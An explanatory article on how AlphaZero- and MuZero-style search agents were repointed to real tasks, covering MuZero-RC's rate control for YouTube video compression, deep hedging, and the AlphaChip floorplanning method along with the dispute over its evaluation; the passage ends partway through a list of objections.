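# Game-playing search agents applied to real-world optimization problems

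## What is a game-playing search agent, and why can it be given another task?

A game-playing search agent is a program that chooses its moves by using a trained neural network to guide a search through possible futures. The best known are AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, which the London laboratory DeepMind built between about 2015 and 2019. They reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and MuZero also set records on a suite of old Atari video games. From 2020 on, engineers applied the same programs, or close variants, to problems outside games, such as compressing video, multiplying matrices and writing sorting code. In each case they kept the learning and planning method and replaced the task, the reward and the available actions. This change can be called repointing.

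The terms state, action and reward come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, using a numerical reward as feedback. In Go, two players alternately place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. The state is the situation in which the program chooses a move. It includes the stones on the board, whose turn it is, and the last few positions, because the rules forbid repeating a position. An action is a move, and the action space is the set of available moves, which on an empty board is 361 points plus the option to pass. The reward comes only at the end of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

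The neural network computes a policy and a value. A policy gives a probability to each possible action in a state. A value estimates the total reward still to come from that state, so a value near +1 in Go means that the player to move is almost sure to win. AlphaZero gets both from a single network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) writes this network as (p, v) = f(s), where s is the board position, p is a list of move probabilities and v is the value, a single number.

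### One round of Monte Carlo tree search

Looking ahead in Go is hard because the tree of possible moves is so large. In Dwarkesh's interview *Eric Jang* (May 2026), Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, puts the naive count at roughly 361 choices on each of up to 300 turns, or 361^300 lines of play. Chess programs had long relied on minimax search, which tries all the moves as far ahead as it can and assumes the opponent makes the best reply. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which appeared in 2006, instead samples the tree and deliberately leaves moves out. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls how strange this seemed to researchers who had grown up with minimax, but it worked much better in Go.

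MCTS grows a tree in which each node is a state and each branch is an action. For each branch, the program stores a visit count N, an average value Q, and the probability P that the policy assigned to that action. One round of search in AlphaZero's version of MCTS runs as follows.

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program walks down the tree, always taking the branch with the highest score under the rule below, until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined.
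2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree, with one new branch for each legal move. Every new branch starts with N = 0, Q = 0 and a P from the policy.
3. Evaluation: the network estimates the value v of the new position. Older Go programs played the game out to the end with quick, rough moves at this point, and AlphaGo combined such playouts with a network's estimate.
4. Backup: the program carries v back up the path it took, adds one to N on each branch along the way, and recomputes each Q as the average of all the values found beneath that branch. A position that is good for one player counts as bad for the other.

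The selection rule decides where the effort goes. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), give it in this form: in state s, choose the action a that maximizes

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here the total counts visits to all the actions available in s, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus that is larger for moves to which the policy gives a high probability, and it shrinks as N, the number of times the search has tried the move, grows.

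Suppose that c = 1 and that the search has made 15 visits from some position. Nine went to a corner move with Q = 0.5 and P = 0.2, and six went to a center move with Q = 0.4 and P = 0.6. Twenty other moves share the remaining probability equally, so none of them scores above 0.04. The square root of 15 is about 3.87. The corner move scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 3.87 / 10, or about 0.58. The center move scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 3.87 / 7, or about 0.73, so the search explores it next even though its results so far are worse. If its Q stays at 0.4, its bonus shrinks with each visit, and after eight more visits the corner move has the higher score.

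AlphaZero ran 800 such rounds for each move in training. It then picked a move at random in proportion to the visit counts, while in matches it played the move with the most visits. Visit counts are a steadier guide than Q, because one overestimate can inflate the average of a move the search has rarely tried.

### How AlphaZero learns from its own search

The visit counts that come out of a search usually point to better moves than the network's first guess, and AlphaZero's training depends on that gap. The program plays both sides of a game and runs a search before every move. For each position it stores the share of visits that each move received, written π, and the eventual result of the game, written z. Training then adjusts the network to make the following quantity small, along with a minor penalty on large network weights:

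(z − v)² − π · log p

The squared term pulls the value toward the game's result, and the other term pulls the policy toward the visit shares. The updated network makes the next searches stronger, and those searches produce better targets, so the program improves from random play without any human games. Dwarkesh points out that because the search offers an improved move at every turn, the program doesn't have to work out afterward which of 300 moves deserves credit for the win. He calls the improvement strict, which is a little too strong, since the AlphaGo Zero paper says "usually".

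That paper also measured how much search contributes after training. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. AlphaGo Zero's network playing alone had a rating of 3,055, which made it roughly as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo. Using search to plan during play raised the rating to 5,185.

All of this planning used the true rules of the game. AlphaZero applied them within its search tree to determine which moves are legal, which position follows from a move, and whether the game has ended. Most practical problems do not come with such rules, which limited where the method could be used.

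### How MuZero plans without the rules

MuZero replaces the rules with a learned model, a network that predicts what an action will lead to. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) divides this model into three connected functions. In an Atari game, the representation function turns the last 32 screen images and their accompanying actions into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns the next hidden state and a predicted immediate reward. The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value. Tree search works much as it does in AlphaZero, except that each expansion calls the dynamics function instead of applying the rules.

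DeepMind trained the three together on stretches of recorded play. It fed the model the actions that the program had taken and compared the model's predictions over five steps with what had happened. The predicted reward should match the observed reward, the predicted policy should match the visit shares from the search, and the predicted value should match the return. The hidden state does not need to contain enough information to redraw the screen. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020), in *MuZero*, DeepMind's public account of the work, offer the analogy that knowing an umbrella keeps you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of raindrops.

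Two smaller changes in MuZero mattered just as much for later uses. First, AlphaZero was designed for two players and a single result at the end, while MuZero also handles one player and rewards that arrive along the way. It does this by adding the rewards observed over the next several steps to the search's estimate of what follows. Second, MuZero rescales Q to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found so far in the current search tree. The size of the scores in a new task isn't known in advance, and without rescaling, Q and the exploration bonus would not be on comparable scales.

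MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go and beat the previous best Atari program, R2D2, in 42 of 57 games. Planning helped more in Go than in Atari. In Go, the trained program kept improving with up to a hundred times the search time it had in training. In Atari, the gain was slight and levelled off at about 100 rounds of search, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there, as Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest.

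The phrase "without rules" applies only to MuZero's search. The program still practiced in the real game, which supplied the screen images or board positions, the legal moves at each turn actually played, and the score. In the main experiment, it practiced for 20 billion frames of Atari. A variant that re-ran its searches on old recordings needed only 200 million frames per game, but scored lower.

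### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. In March 2016, in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. According to Plaat, experts in computer games had thought such a result was at least ten years away. AlphaGo's training started from games played by human experts. AlphaGo Zero (2017) trained without them and, after three days, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero, first described in December 2017, removed the parts specific to Go. The journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), reports that AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against the chess program Stockfish, and won 91.2% of games against the shogi champion Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero. MuZero followed as a preprint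 in November 2019 and in the journal *Nature* in December 2020.

DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each of chess, shogi and Go, so the trained chess player could not play shogi. The copies shared the same algorithm, network architecture and nearly all settings; only the exploration noise and the schedule of learning rates changed from game to game. In that sense, chess and shogi were already new tasks for a Go program, though easy ones, since all three are board games with much in common.

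### What engineers get for free with a game

The most obvious advantage of games is that their rules are exact, so a few pages of code make a perfect simulator, a program that stands in for the real system while the agent trains or plans. Go has no chance element and hides nothing from either player, so a simulated sequence of moves leads to the same position as it would in a real game.

A game also has an exact score, although even in Go, which people have played for thousands of years, somebody had to choose a score that a computer could calculate. Human players end a game by agreeing on which stones are dead, and a computer cannot easily do that. Silver and colleagues therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with Tromp-Taylor scoring, an unambiguous rule set that a program can apply to any final position, and used Chinese rules for the evaluation matches. As Jang explains to Dwarkesh, Tromp-Taylor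 can credit a player with points that any human would regard as lost, so programs have to play such positions out. This mismatch does little harm in Go.

Games also allow unlimited practice. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialized chips generating the games. Self-play also gave it an equally strong opponent at every stage, which a single-player task lacks. Physical equipment allows far less practice. In the BBC's *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube* (December 2020), David Silver of DeepMind gave the example of a robot that is expensive to run and has to learn from few experiences.

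Finally, a game has no consequences outside the board. A terrible move uses a little electricity and produces a useful training example. The agent itself has no actuator, meaning nothing that carries out its chosen action in the world outside the program. When AlphaGo played in Seoul, a person placed its stones. When DeepMind was already trying MuZero on video compression, the computer scientist Wendy Hall, then a member of the British government's AI council, told the BBC she worried that the company's teams were putting less effort into unintended consequences than into performance.

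### The recipe for repointing

The search and the learning rule stay the same when the agent is given another task. The program still selects, expands, evaluates and backs up, and the network learns its policy from visit counts and its value estimates from results. This part has also become cheap. Jang told Dwarkesh that a strong Go program once took a research team and millions of dollars, but now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing. The engineers also don't need a collection of good solutions for the agent to imitate, since AlphaZero had none.

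They do have to supply a description of the state that a network can read, an action space, a reward, and a simulator or, for a MuZero-style agent, enough recorded or live experience to learn a model from. The AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver and colleagues gave an early version of this list, meant only for moving to another board game, which consisted of the rules, the scoring, the grid-shaped input and the symmetries of the Go board. Later engineering projects define the same elements in more unusual ways. For instance, *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) treats programming as a single-player game in which each move adds one processor instruction. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) names AlphaProof as the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. AlphaProof proves formal mathematical statements using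 language models and AlphaZero's search.

In a recent example from finance, an investor has sold a complicated contract that will cost an uncertain amount on a fixed date, and holds a portfolio of simpler assets to offset the loss. *Deep Hedging under Non-Convexity* (Maggiolo, Nuti and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a game between the investor and the market and applies AlphaZero and MuZero to it.

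| What engineers supply | In Go | In the hedging task |
|---|---|---|
| State description | Stones, recent positions, player to move | Date, current holdings, market prices, wealth after trading costs |
| Action space | Place a stone or pass | Choose the holdings for the next period |
| Reward | Win or loss at the end | Zero until the contract ends, then a score for final wealth that reflects the investor's attitude to risk |
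| Simulator | The rules | A random model of the market; for MuZero, a fixed set of market histories drawn in advance |

Deep hedging, the usual method in the industry, improves a trading strategy in small steps. When costs are irregular, it can get stuck on a mediocre strategy because no small change helps, even though a large one would. AlphaZero consistently found near-optimal strategies in such markets. This is decent but limited evidence that its method can work outside games. Maggiolo and colleagues built several of the markets specifically to expose deep hedging's weakness, compared AlphaZero with no other reinforcement learning method, and ran no tests on historical prices. They also assumed that the investor's trades never move the market, which makes the simulator much easier to write but is false for anyone who trades in large amounts.

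## How did MuZero learn to control video compression on YouTube?

MuZero's first full-scale commercial use was to set the compression level of each frame in YouTube videos, according to *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* (Kahn, 2022). DeepMind built the agent with Google and named it MuZero-RC, for "rate controller". *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov et al., 2022) describes its training and testing.

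The agent works inside libvpx, an open-source version of VP9, a codec that YouTube uses widely. A codec is a program that compresses a video and later decompresses it for the viewer. libvpx predicts most frames from frames it has already encoded and stores only the prediction errors. It rounds those errors to save more space, and the quantization parameter (QP), a whole number from 0 to 255, sets how coarsely it rounds them. A lower QP keeps more detail but uses more bits.

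The rate controller picks a QP for each frame. Mandhane and colleagues studied a mode, common for on-demand video, in which the user specifies a target bitrate (the average number of bits per second of video) and the encoder goes through the video twice. On the first pass, it collects rough statistics about every frame, such as the amount of motion and how well one frame predicts the next. On the second pass, it encodes the frames one by one, with the rate controller choosing each QP in turn. The aim is the best possible picture without exceeding the target bitrate.

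Picture quality here means the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the compressed video with the original pixel by pixel:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between original and compressed pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and higher is better. At 38 dB, a typical pixel is off by about 3.

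### Why choosing a compression level takes planning

A five-second clip at 512 kilobits per second (kbps) has a budget of 2,560 kilobits, or about 17 for each of 150 frames. If the first half shows a person talking and the second half shows a sports highlight, the later frames need more bits because they contain more motion. But if the controller uses 20 kilobits on each of the first 75 frames, only about 14 remain for each of the later ones.

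The encoder also predicts many frames from a few reference frames, so extra bits spent on a reference frame can improve all the frames predicted from it. This makes it hard to judge the choice of QP for a frame until much later in the video.

An earlier DeepMind and Google project measured how much room there was for improvement. In *Neural Rate Control for Video Encoding using Imitation Learning*, Mao, Gu and colleagues (2020) count 256^150 possible QP sequences for a 150-frame clip. For each of 1,600 videos, they searched for a good sequence by making random changes and keeping those that helped. The resulting files were on average 13% smaller than those from libvpx's rate controller at equal quality.

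Such a search is too slow for routine use because every attempt means encoding the video again. Mao and colleagues therefore trained a network to imitate the sequences that the search had found. On 200 new videos, the network reduced bitrate by a median of 8.5%. An early version met the target bitrate on only about 20% of test videos. Among other fixes, the researchers added an ordinary feedback rule that raised the QP when the encoder had used more bits than a preset range allowed and lowered it when the encoder had used fewer. MuZero-RC learns from its own attempts instead of imitating example sequences.

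### How the engineers set up the task

Encoding a video is treated as a single-player game in which each move chooses one of 256 possible QPs for the next frame. The finished video must not exceed the target bitrate. Before each move, the agent receives first-pass statistics for the whole clip and the QP, size and PSNR of every frame encoded so far. It also receives the next frame's position and type, the clip's duration, the target bitrate, and the share of the budget already spent. It does not receive the pictures themselves.

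The simulator is libvpx itself, so practice runs behave exactly as real ones do. Most engineering tasks have no simulator this accurate. But libvpx is slow. Mao and colleagues measured more than 300 milliseconds to encode a frame, while an Atari simulator runs about 6,000 steps a second.

In training, MuZero-RC runs 200 rounds of tree search inside its learned model to choose each QP, then calls the real encoder only once per frame, with the chosen QP. If every round called the encoder, as AlphaZero's search uses the real rules of chess, one frame would take at least a minute at the speed Mao and colleagues measured. A five-second clip would take two and a half hours.

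Unlike the original MuZero's model, the learned model also predicts the PSNR and size of the frame it has just encoded, and the final PSNR and bitrate of the whole clip. Mandhane and colleagues found these extra predictions crucial for planning. They probably help because one result at the end of 150 frames contains very little information about how an encoder behaves.

The training set held 20,000 clips of three to seven seconds at 480p, a fairly low resolution, with five possible target bitrates between 256 and 768 kbps. The agent encoded 400 million frames during 15 hours of training. About 3,000 ordinary processor cores were dedicated to encoding video, and six of Google's specialized chips ran the neural networks.

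### A reward for beating past results

PSNR makes a poor reward by itself because it depends so much on the video. Even among the moderately difficult clips that Mao and colleagues selected, libvpx's PSNR ranged from 25 to 45 dB. A bad result on an easy clip might therefore score higher (say, 40 dB) than a very good result on a hard one (30 dB).

Mandhane and colleagues solved this with a self-competition reward, which compares each attempt with the agent's own past results on the same video at the same target. For every such pair, a table stores a moving average of the PSNR and of the overshoot, which is the bitrate minus the target. The agent receives +1 or −1 at the end of each attempt, under two rules:

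- If the new attempt and the past average are both within the target, the agent earns +1 for matching or beating the average PSNR and −1 for falling short of it.
- If either of them exceeds the target, PSNR doesn't count. The agent earns +1 if the new overshoot is no larger than the average overshoot, and −1 if it is larger.

Suppose past runs averaged 38.0 dB at a bitrate within the target. A new run at 38.2 dB, also within the target, earns +1. A run that reaches 39 dB but exceeds the target by 5 kbps earns −1. If the past average had been 20 kbps over the target, a run 10 kbps over would earn +1, even with a worse picture. The agent therefore learns to prioritize meeting the bitrate target over improving the picture.

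The average then moves toward the new result. In the published pseudocode, the new result gets 90% of the weight, so the successful run raises the average from 38.0 dB to 38.18 dB, and a later run at 38.1 dB would lose. The average rises as the agent improves, so it takes the place of the equally strong opponent that self-play provides in Go.

This method requires a lot of repetition, because the average is a fair baseline only after the agent has encoded the same video at the same target several times. With 20,000 clips and five targets, there are 100,000 clip-target pairs, and 400 million frames amount to roughly 27 attempts at each. Mandhane and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not scale to very large collections, and suggest that a network could learn to predict the baseline instead.

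### Why a single penalty weight did not work

A more common way to handle a constraint is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

PSNR − λ · (bitrate − target)

The weight λ sets how many decibels one kbps is worth, but the right value differs between videos, and between targets for the same video. Across the training set, one more kbps added about 0.005 dB on average, so suppose λ is 0.005. On a busy clip where one more kbps still adds 0.01 dB at the target, the agent gains by overshooting. On a static clip where it adds only 0.002 dB, the agent gains by staying below the target. In each case it stops where one more kbps adds exactly 0.005 dB, which is close to the target only by chance. A separate λ for every video and target would solve this in training, but a newly uploaded video would not have one.

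Mandhane and colleagues trained such an agent for comparison, using Lagrangian relaxation, a standard method that adjusts λ during training. The agent needed several rounds of tuning to become stable and still performed poorly, using 256% more bits than libvpx at equal PSNR. It overshot the target in about 26% of cases, nearly always by more than 5%, and came within 5% of the target in fewer than 1% of cases, as an agent with the wrong λ would.

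This is only one failed attempt, and penalties can work in easier settings. Mao and colleagues used a fixed penalty weight of 0.02 when searching for good QP sequences and always ended up close to the target. But they penalized only overshoot, so leaving bits unused had no benefit, and they optimized one video at a time.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that self-competition is equivalent to a penalty method with the weight fixed at one, if the state also includes the moving averages. The same weight works for every video because both terms are wins and losses rather than decibels and kilobits, so they mean the same thing on each one.

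### How much smaller the videos became

Mandhane and colleagues evaluated MuZero on 3,062 five-second clips from a public collection of YouTube videos, encoding each at nine target bitrates. To compare two controllers, they plotted PSNR against bitrate for each and averaged the difference in bitrate at equal PSNR.

The researchers also tested an augmented version of the agent, which replaces PSNR in the self-competition reward with PSNR − 0.005 × overshoot. Overshoot is negative when the video is under its target bitrate, so saving 100 kbps counts as much as gaining 0.5 dB. This gives the agent a reason to save bits where they would hardly improve the picture.

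| | libvpx | MuZero-RC | Augmented MuZero-RC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in bitrate at equal PSNR | (baseline) | −4.72% | −6.28% |
| Cases over the target | 64.00% | 20.34% | 16.10% |
| Cases more than 5% over the target | 6.13% | 2.04% | 2.25% |
| Cases within 5% of the target | 71.34% | 84.14% | 70.12% |

The savings were consistent across five training runs, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points for the basic agent and 0.2 for the augmented one. They were smaller when measured with VMAF, a metric meant to track what viewers notice, with the augmented agent saving 1.88%. The 64% figure overstates libvpx's problem, since most of its overshoots are tiny.

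The earlier imitation project's 8.5% saving is larger than either of these, but it is hard to compare with them because it is a median at a single target, on a different set of videos and with a different encoder setting. The imitation network was also less reliable at keeping to the target. When the target was 512 kbps, 14% of its videos exceeded 520 kbps, compared with 1% for libvpx.

Individual clips suggest where MuZero-RC's savings come from. In one clip with a scene change near the end, libvpx ran out of bits and encoded the last frames badly, while MuZero-RC had saved enough bits over the first 140 frames to encode them at reasonable quality. In another, MuZero-RC used more bits on one reference frame, which improved every frame that followed.

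Chenjie Gu of DeepMind told Kahn that engineers usually give a lot of bits to the first frame of a scene and to a reference frame about ten frames later. MuZero-RC often did this for only one of the two, which was enough for many video sequences. The search by Mao and colleagues had also found ways to use fewer bits on such frames than libvpx does. Two quite different methods arrived at a similar strategy, which suggests that libvpx was using more bits on those frames than it needed to.

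### Search in training, a fast policy in use

Rate control has to be quick, so Mandhane and colleagues switched off the tree search in all their tests and used the QP with the highest probability under the policy.

By then, the policy had learned over a million training steps from how often the search visited each action, and had become a fast approximation of what the search would have chosen. Training a fast network to reproduce the results of a slow procedure is called distillation.

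The imitation network of Mao and colleagues took 15 milliseconds per decision on one processor, compared with the 300 milliseconds needed to encode a frame. If MuZero-RC's networks also take about 15 milliseconds per round of search, 200 rounds would take three seconds per frame, ten times as long as the encoding.

Mandhane and colleagues give no results with search switched on, so the effect of removing it is unknown. In other tasks the effect varies widely. AlphaGo Zero was far weaker without search, and Schrittwieser and colleagues found that search gave a clear advantage in the video game Ms. Pac-Man throughout training. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) removed or simplified parts of MuZero in a range of environments and found that search helped most during training, by providing better targets for the policy and more useful experience. After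 training, search made a big difference in only two of the environments, Go on a small 9-by-9 board and Acrobot, a simulated pendulum with two joints. Search may well add little to a trained policy in rate control too, since the first-pass statistics already give the policy an outline of the whole clip.

MuZero-RC uses search only during training and runs as an ordinary neural network afterward. It can still save bits for a later scene change without simulating the rest of the video, because those statistics contain signs of the change and it learned during training to use fewer bits when they are present.

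### MuZero-RC in production

In February 2022, DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* announced that MuZero-RC was running on "a portion" of YouTube's live traffic and had cut bitrate by 4% on average. Anton Zhernov of DeepMind told Kahn that it was used on most videos. The 4% is a little below the savings in the paper, but production covers far more varied videos than the paper's five-second 480p clips.

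Neither account says whether the production version uses search. It seems much more likely to use the distilled policy, because a controller handling YouTube's uploads is under at least as much time pressure as one in a test. YouTube's engineers also added hand-written rules for slideshows, which the agent had compressed badly. The agent chooses each QP while the encoder is running, but the output is an ordinary video file that any VP9 player can open.

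Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) reports that MuZero had since also begun to help decide how the encoder groups frames and which frames it uses as references. This saved more bits, though Google DeepMind gives no figure.

libvpx itself now has a place to plug in such a controller. Debian's *vpx_ext_ratectrl.h*, a file from version 1.16.0 of the library, lets an outside model set the QP, the grouping of frames, and a multiplier that weighs size against quality within a frame. If the model returns −1 for the QP or the multiplier, libvpx uses its own default. Alliance for Open Media's *Add APIs to allow external rate control* (2025) brings nearly the same interface to the encoder for AV1, a newer codec. Neither file mentions MuZero, so they are evidence of interest in outside controllers in general, and YouTube may or may not be using MuZero with AV1.

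The most recent direct evidence that YouTube still uses MuZero for compression is thin, since it comes from Google DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero*, an undated web page that lists this as a current use. *YouTube's next big upgrade could make videos use 30% less data* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports that YouTube plans to start streaming in a new codec, AV2, in early 2027. AV2 compresses about 30% better than AV1, a far larger gain than better rate control achieved in VP9, but viewers' devices need new software or hardware to decode it, while MuZero-RC required no change to those devices.

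Researchers continue to use reinforcement learning to decide how many bits newer codecs should spend on each frame. *Reinforced Rate Control for Neural Video Compression via Inter-Frame Rate-Distortion Awareness* (2026) applies it to codecs that compress video with neural networks. Its rate controller uses one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value.

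## Did reinforcement learning design better chip floorplans?

Before MuZero-RC, Google had already used reinforcement learning to lay out parts of its own computer chips. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) described the method in a preprint, and *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) presented it in *Nature*. Google named the method AlphaChip in 2024 and has used its layouts in several generations of TPUs, the chips on which Google trains and runs AI models. It is still disputed whether these layouts are better than those older methods would have produced.

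A chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a computing core. Each block has a netlist, which lists its components and the connections between them. Most components are standard cells, simple logic gates that can number in the millions. A block also has up to a few hundred macros, which are much larger components, mostly memory. Floorplanning means deciding where all these components go. Designers usually place the macros first, and software then fits the cells around them and routes the wires.

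A poor macro layout makes the wires longer, which wastes power and delays signals, and it can crowd too many wires into one area. Engineers measure the delays by worst negative slack, which is how late the latest signal arrives, and total negative slack, which is the combined lateness of all the late signals. Commercial software takes up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout, and human designers go through many such rounds over several months.

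### How AlphaChip places the macros

To build a layout, AlphaChip starts with an empty grid, typically about 30 cells wide and 30 high, and a list of macros sorted from largest to smallest.

1. The neural network reads the netlist, the positions of the macros placed so far, and the size and connections of the next one.
2. It gives a probability to each grid cell. The program rules out cells where the macro would overlap another or make the area too dense.
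3. The program picks a cell at random according to these probabilities, puts the macro there, and goes on to the next.
4. After the last macro, a fast approximate method places the standard cells, which the program has grouped into a few thousand clusters. It treats connections as springs that pull the clusters together.
5. The program scores the whole layout. Every earlier move has a reward of zero.

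The score in the *Nature* paper is

R = −wirelength − 0.01 · congestion − 0.01 · density

The wirelength of a connection is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle containing all the points it joins. Congestion is the average crowding in the busiest 10% of grid cells. The score is a proxy for a full evaluation, which takes hours and is too slow for training that needs tens of thousands of scored layouts. Researchers also disagree about how well the score predicts the quality of the finished chip.

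AlphaChip learns by proximal policy optimization, a policy-gradient method. After a batch of finished layouts, training makes moves more likely if they led to a better score than the value network predicted, and less likely if they led to a worse one. The method limits how much the policy can change in one update.

The network also has to handle netlists it wasn't trained on. Mirhoseini and colleagues used a graph network, which stores a list of numbers for each component and each connection. The network repeatedly updates each connection's numbers from the two components it joins, and each component's numbers from the average of its connections, so a component's numbers come to reflect its surroundings. The researchers first trained this part of the network to predict the scores of 10,000 layouts. They then pre-trained the whole agent for 48 hours on 20 TPU blocks and fine-tuned it for up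 to six hours on each new block. The method's main advertised advantage is that it learns from earlier chips, while older placement programs start from scratch every time.

### A game without tree search

Mirhoseini and colleagues compare floorplanning to a game whose pieces, board and winning conditions change from chip to chip. They estimate that 1,000 clusters can be arranged on a grid of 1,000 cells in more than 10^2,500 ways, compared with 10^360 positions in Go. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) compares the method to AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

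AlphaChip is closely related to game-playing search agents such as AlphaZero, but it isn't one because it has no tree search. In both training and use, it chooses each placement with one pass through the network, without exploring what might follow. Like AlphaZero, it has a policy and a value function, makes one move at a time, receives a single result at the end, and learns from its own attempts instead of human examples.

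AlphaChip has no search to suggest better moves, so it must learn from final scores alone which of perhaps a few hundred placements helped. Fine-tuning partly compensates, because the agent tries many complete layouts of the same block, which is itself a kind of search.

Even the sequence of moves is partly a convenience. The underlying problem is to choose a whole layout, which receives one score. The researchers split it into steps because that made the limits on overlap and density easier to enforce.

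### Google's evidence

The *Nature* paper compares AlphaChip on five TPU blocks with Google's human designers and with RePlAce, a leading academic program that treats components as electric charges that repel one another. AlphaChip's worst negative slack was better than the human designers' on all five blocks. In the first block, its latest signal was 84 picoseconds late instead of 136. Its wires were shorter on three blocks and very slightly longer on two. Its total negative slack was worse on three blocks, including one where it was 170 nanoseconds against the designers' 98. This is a good result for a few hours of computing, but it doesn't quite support the paper's statement that the layouts were superior or comparable in all key metrics.

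The paper does not compare AlphaChip with commercial placement software, whose licenses generally forbid publishing such comparisons. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) describes an internal comparison from May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. Each block's engineer ranked anonymous layouts by their final measurements, and seven experts reviewed the rankings before anyone learned which method produced each layout. AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. It beat the other on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4.

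If the methods were equally good, a result at least as lopsided as 13 to 4 would occur by chance about one time in 20, and one at least as lopsided as 15 to 1 about one time in 2,000. The blind ranking is also a strength. But outsiders can't see the layouts or check how well Google's engineers set up the commercial programs.

Goldie and colleagues also list how many AlphaChip layouts went into production designs.

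| Chip | Date | AlphaChip layouts |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 |
| Trillium (sixth-generation TPU) | October 2022 | 25 |
| Axion (general-purpose data center processor) | March 2024 | 7 |

Google DeepMind says that AlphaChip's wirelength advantage over the human design team grew with each TPU generation, and that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its most advanced chips.

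### Simulated annealing as a baseline

Some of the earliest criticism came from a group of Google researchers, who argued in an unpublished paper, *Stronger Baselines*, that the *Nature* paper had compared AlphaChip with a weak version of simulated annealing, a placement method from the 1980s.

Simulated annealing involves no neural network and learns nothing from earlier chips. It starts with some layout and repeatedly tries a small random change, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost, and it also keeps some that raise it, since a layout may have to get slightly worse before it can get much better. In the standard version, the chance of accepting a change that raises the cost by Δ is

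e^(−Δ/T)

Here T is called the temperature, and the program gradually lowers it. At T = 0.005, the program has a 37% chance of accepting a change that adds 0.005 to the cost. At T = 0.001, the chance is below 1%. The program therefore explores widely at first and accepts fewer changes that raise the cost toward the end.

The critics inside Google added two kinds of random change and a better starting layout, and gave both methods equal computing time. Markov (2024) reports in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that this version usually beat AlphaChip on AlphaChip's own score and took less time. Google declined to let the researchers publish. Goldie and colleagues quote the company's review committee, which found that the researchers' experiments did not support their conclusions. Goldie and colleagues also report getting much better results from AlphaChip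 than the researchers did.

Google fired one of the critics, Satrajit Chatterjee, in 2022. He sued for wrongful termination, alleging fraud in the *Nature* research. Goldie and colleagues deny misconduct and cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee had said he had no evidence for his suspicion.

### The dispute from 2023 to 2024

Google released much of AlphaChip's code in 2022, which allowed outsiders to test it. A group at the University of California, San Diego posted its results in February 2023 and revised them heavily in March 2026. The current version is *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). In the original tests, a commercial program from Cadence produced the best layouts, followed by simulated annealing and then AlphaChip. The Cadence program was also by far the fastest, taking three minutes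 compared with 12.5 hours for annealing and 32.3 hours for AlphaChip, according to *Updates Spark Uproar* (Communications of the ACM, 2024).

The group also identified a step missing from the *Nature* paper. Before AlphaChip ran, Google's workflow used a rough placement from commercial software to help group the standard cells. Without that placement, some results were up to 10% worse.

In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) combined these findings with those of *Stronger Baselines* and concluded that AlphaChip was inferior to human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. That September, *Nature*'s editors added a note to the original paper warning that its performance claims were in question, and began an investigation. The commentary that had introduced the paper in *Nature* was retracted by its author.

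The investigation ended in Google's favor. According to Goldie and colleagues, an editor wrote to them in April 2024 that there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 *Nature* published an addendum by the original authors and removed the warning. At the same time, Google released an AlphaChip model already trained on 20 TPU blocks. Markov (2024) replied that the addendum did not answer his main objections and added results for only one more private block. The outcome is evidence against the charge of misconduct, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AlphaChip beats a well-tuned rival, which the San Diego tests examined.

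Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean answered those tests in November 2024. They made four main objections:

- The San Diego group did no pre-training. In the *Nature* paper, an untrained agent needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one could do in six on Ariane, an open-source processor.
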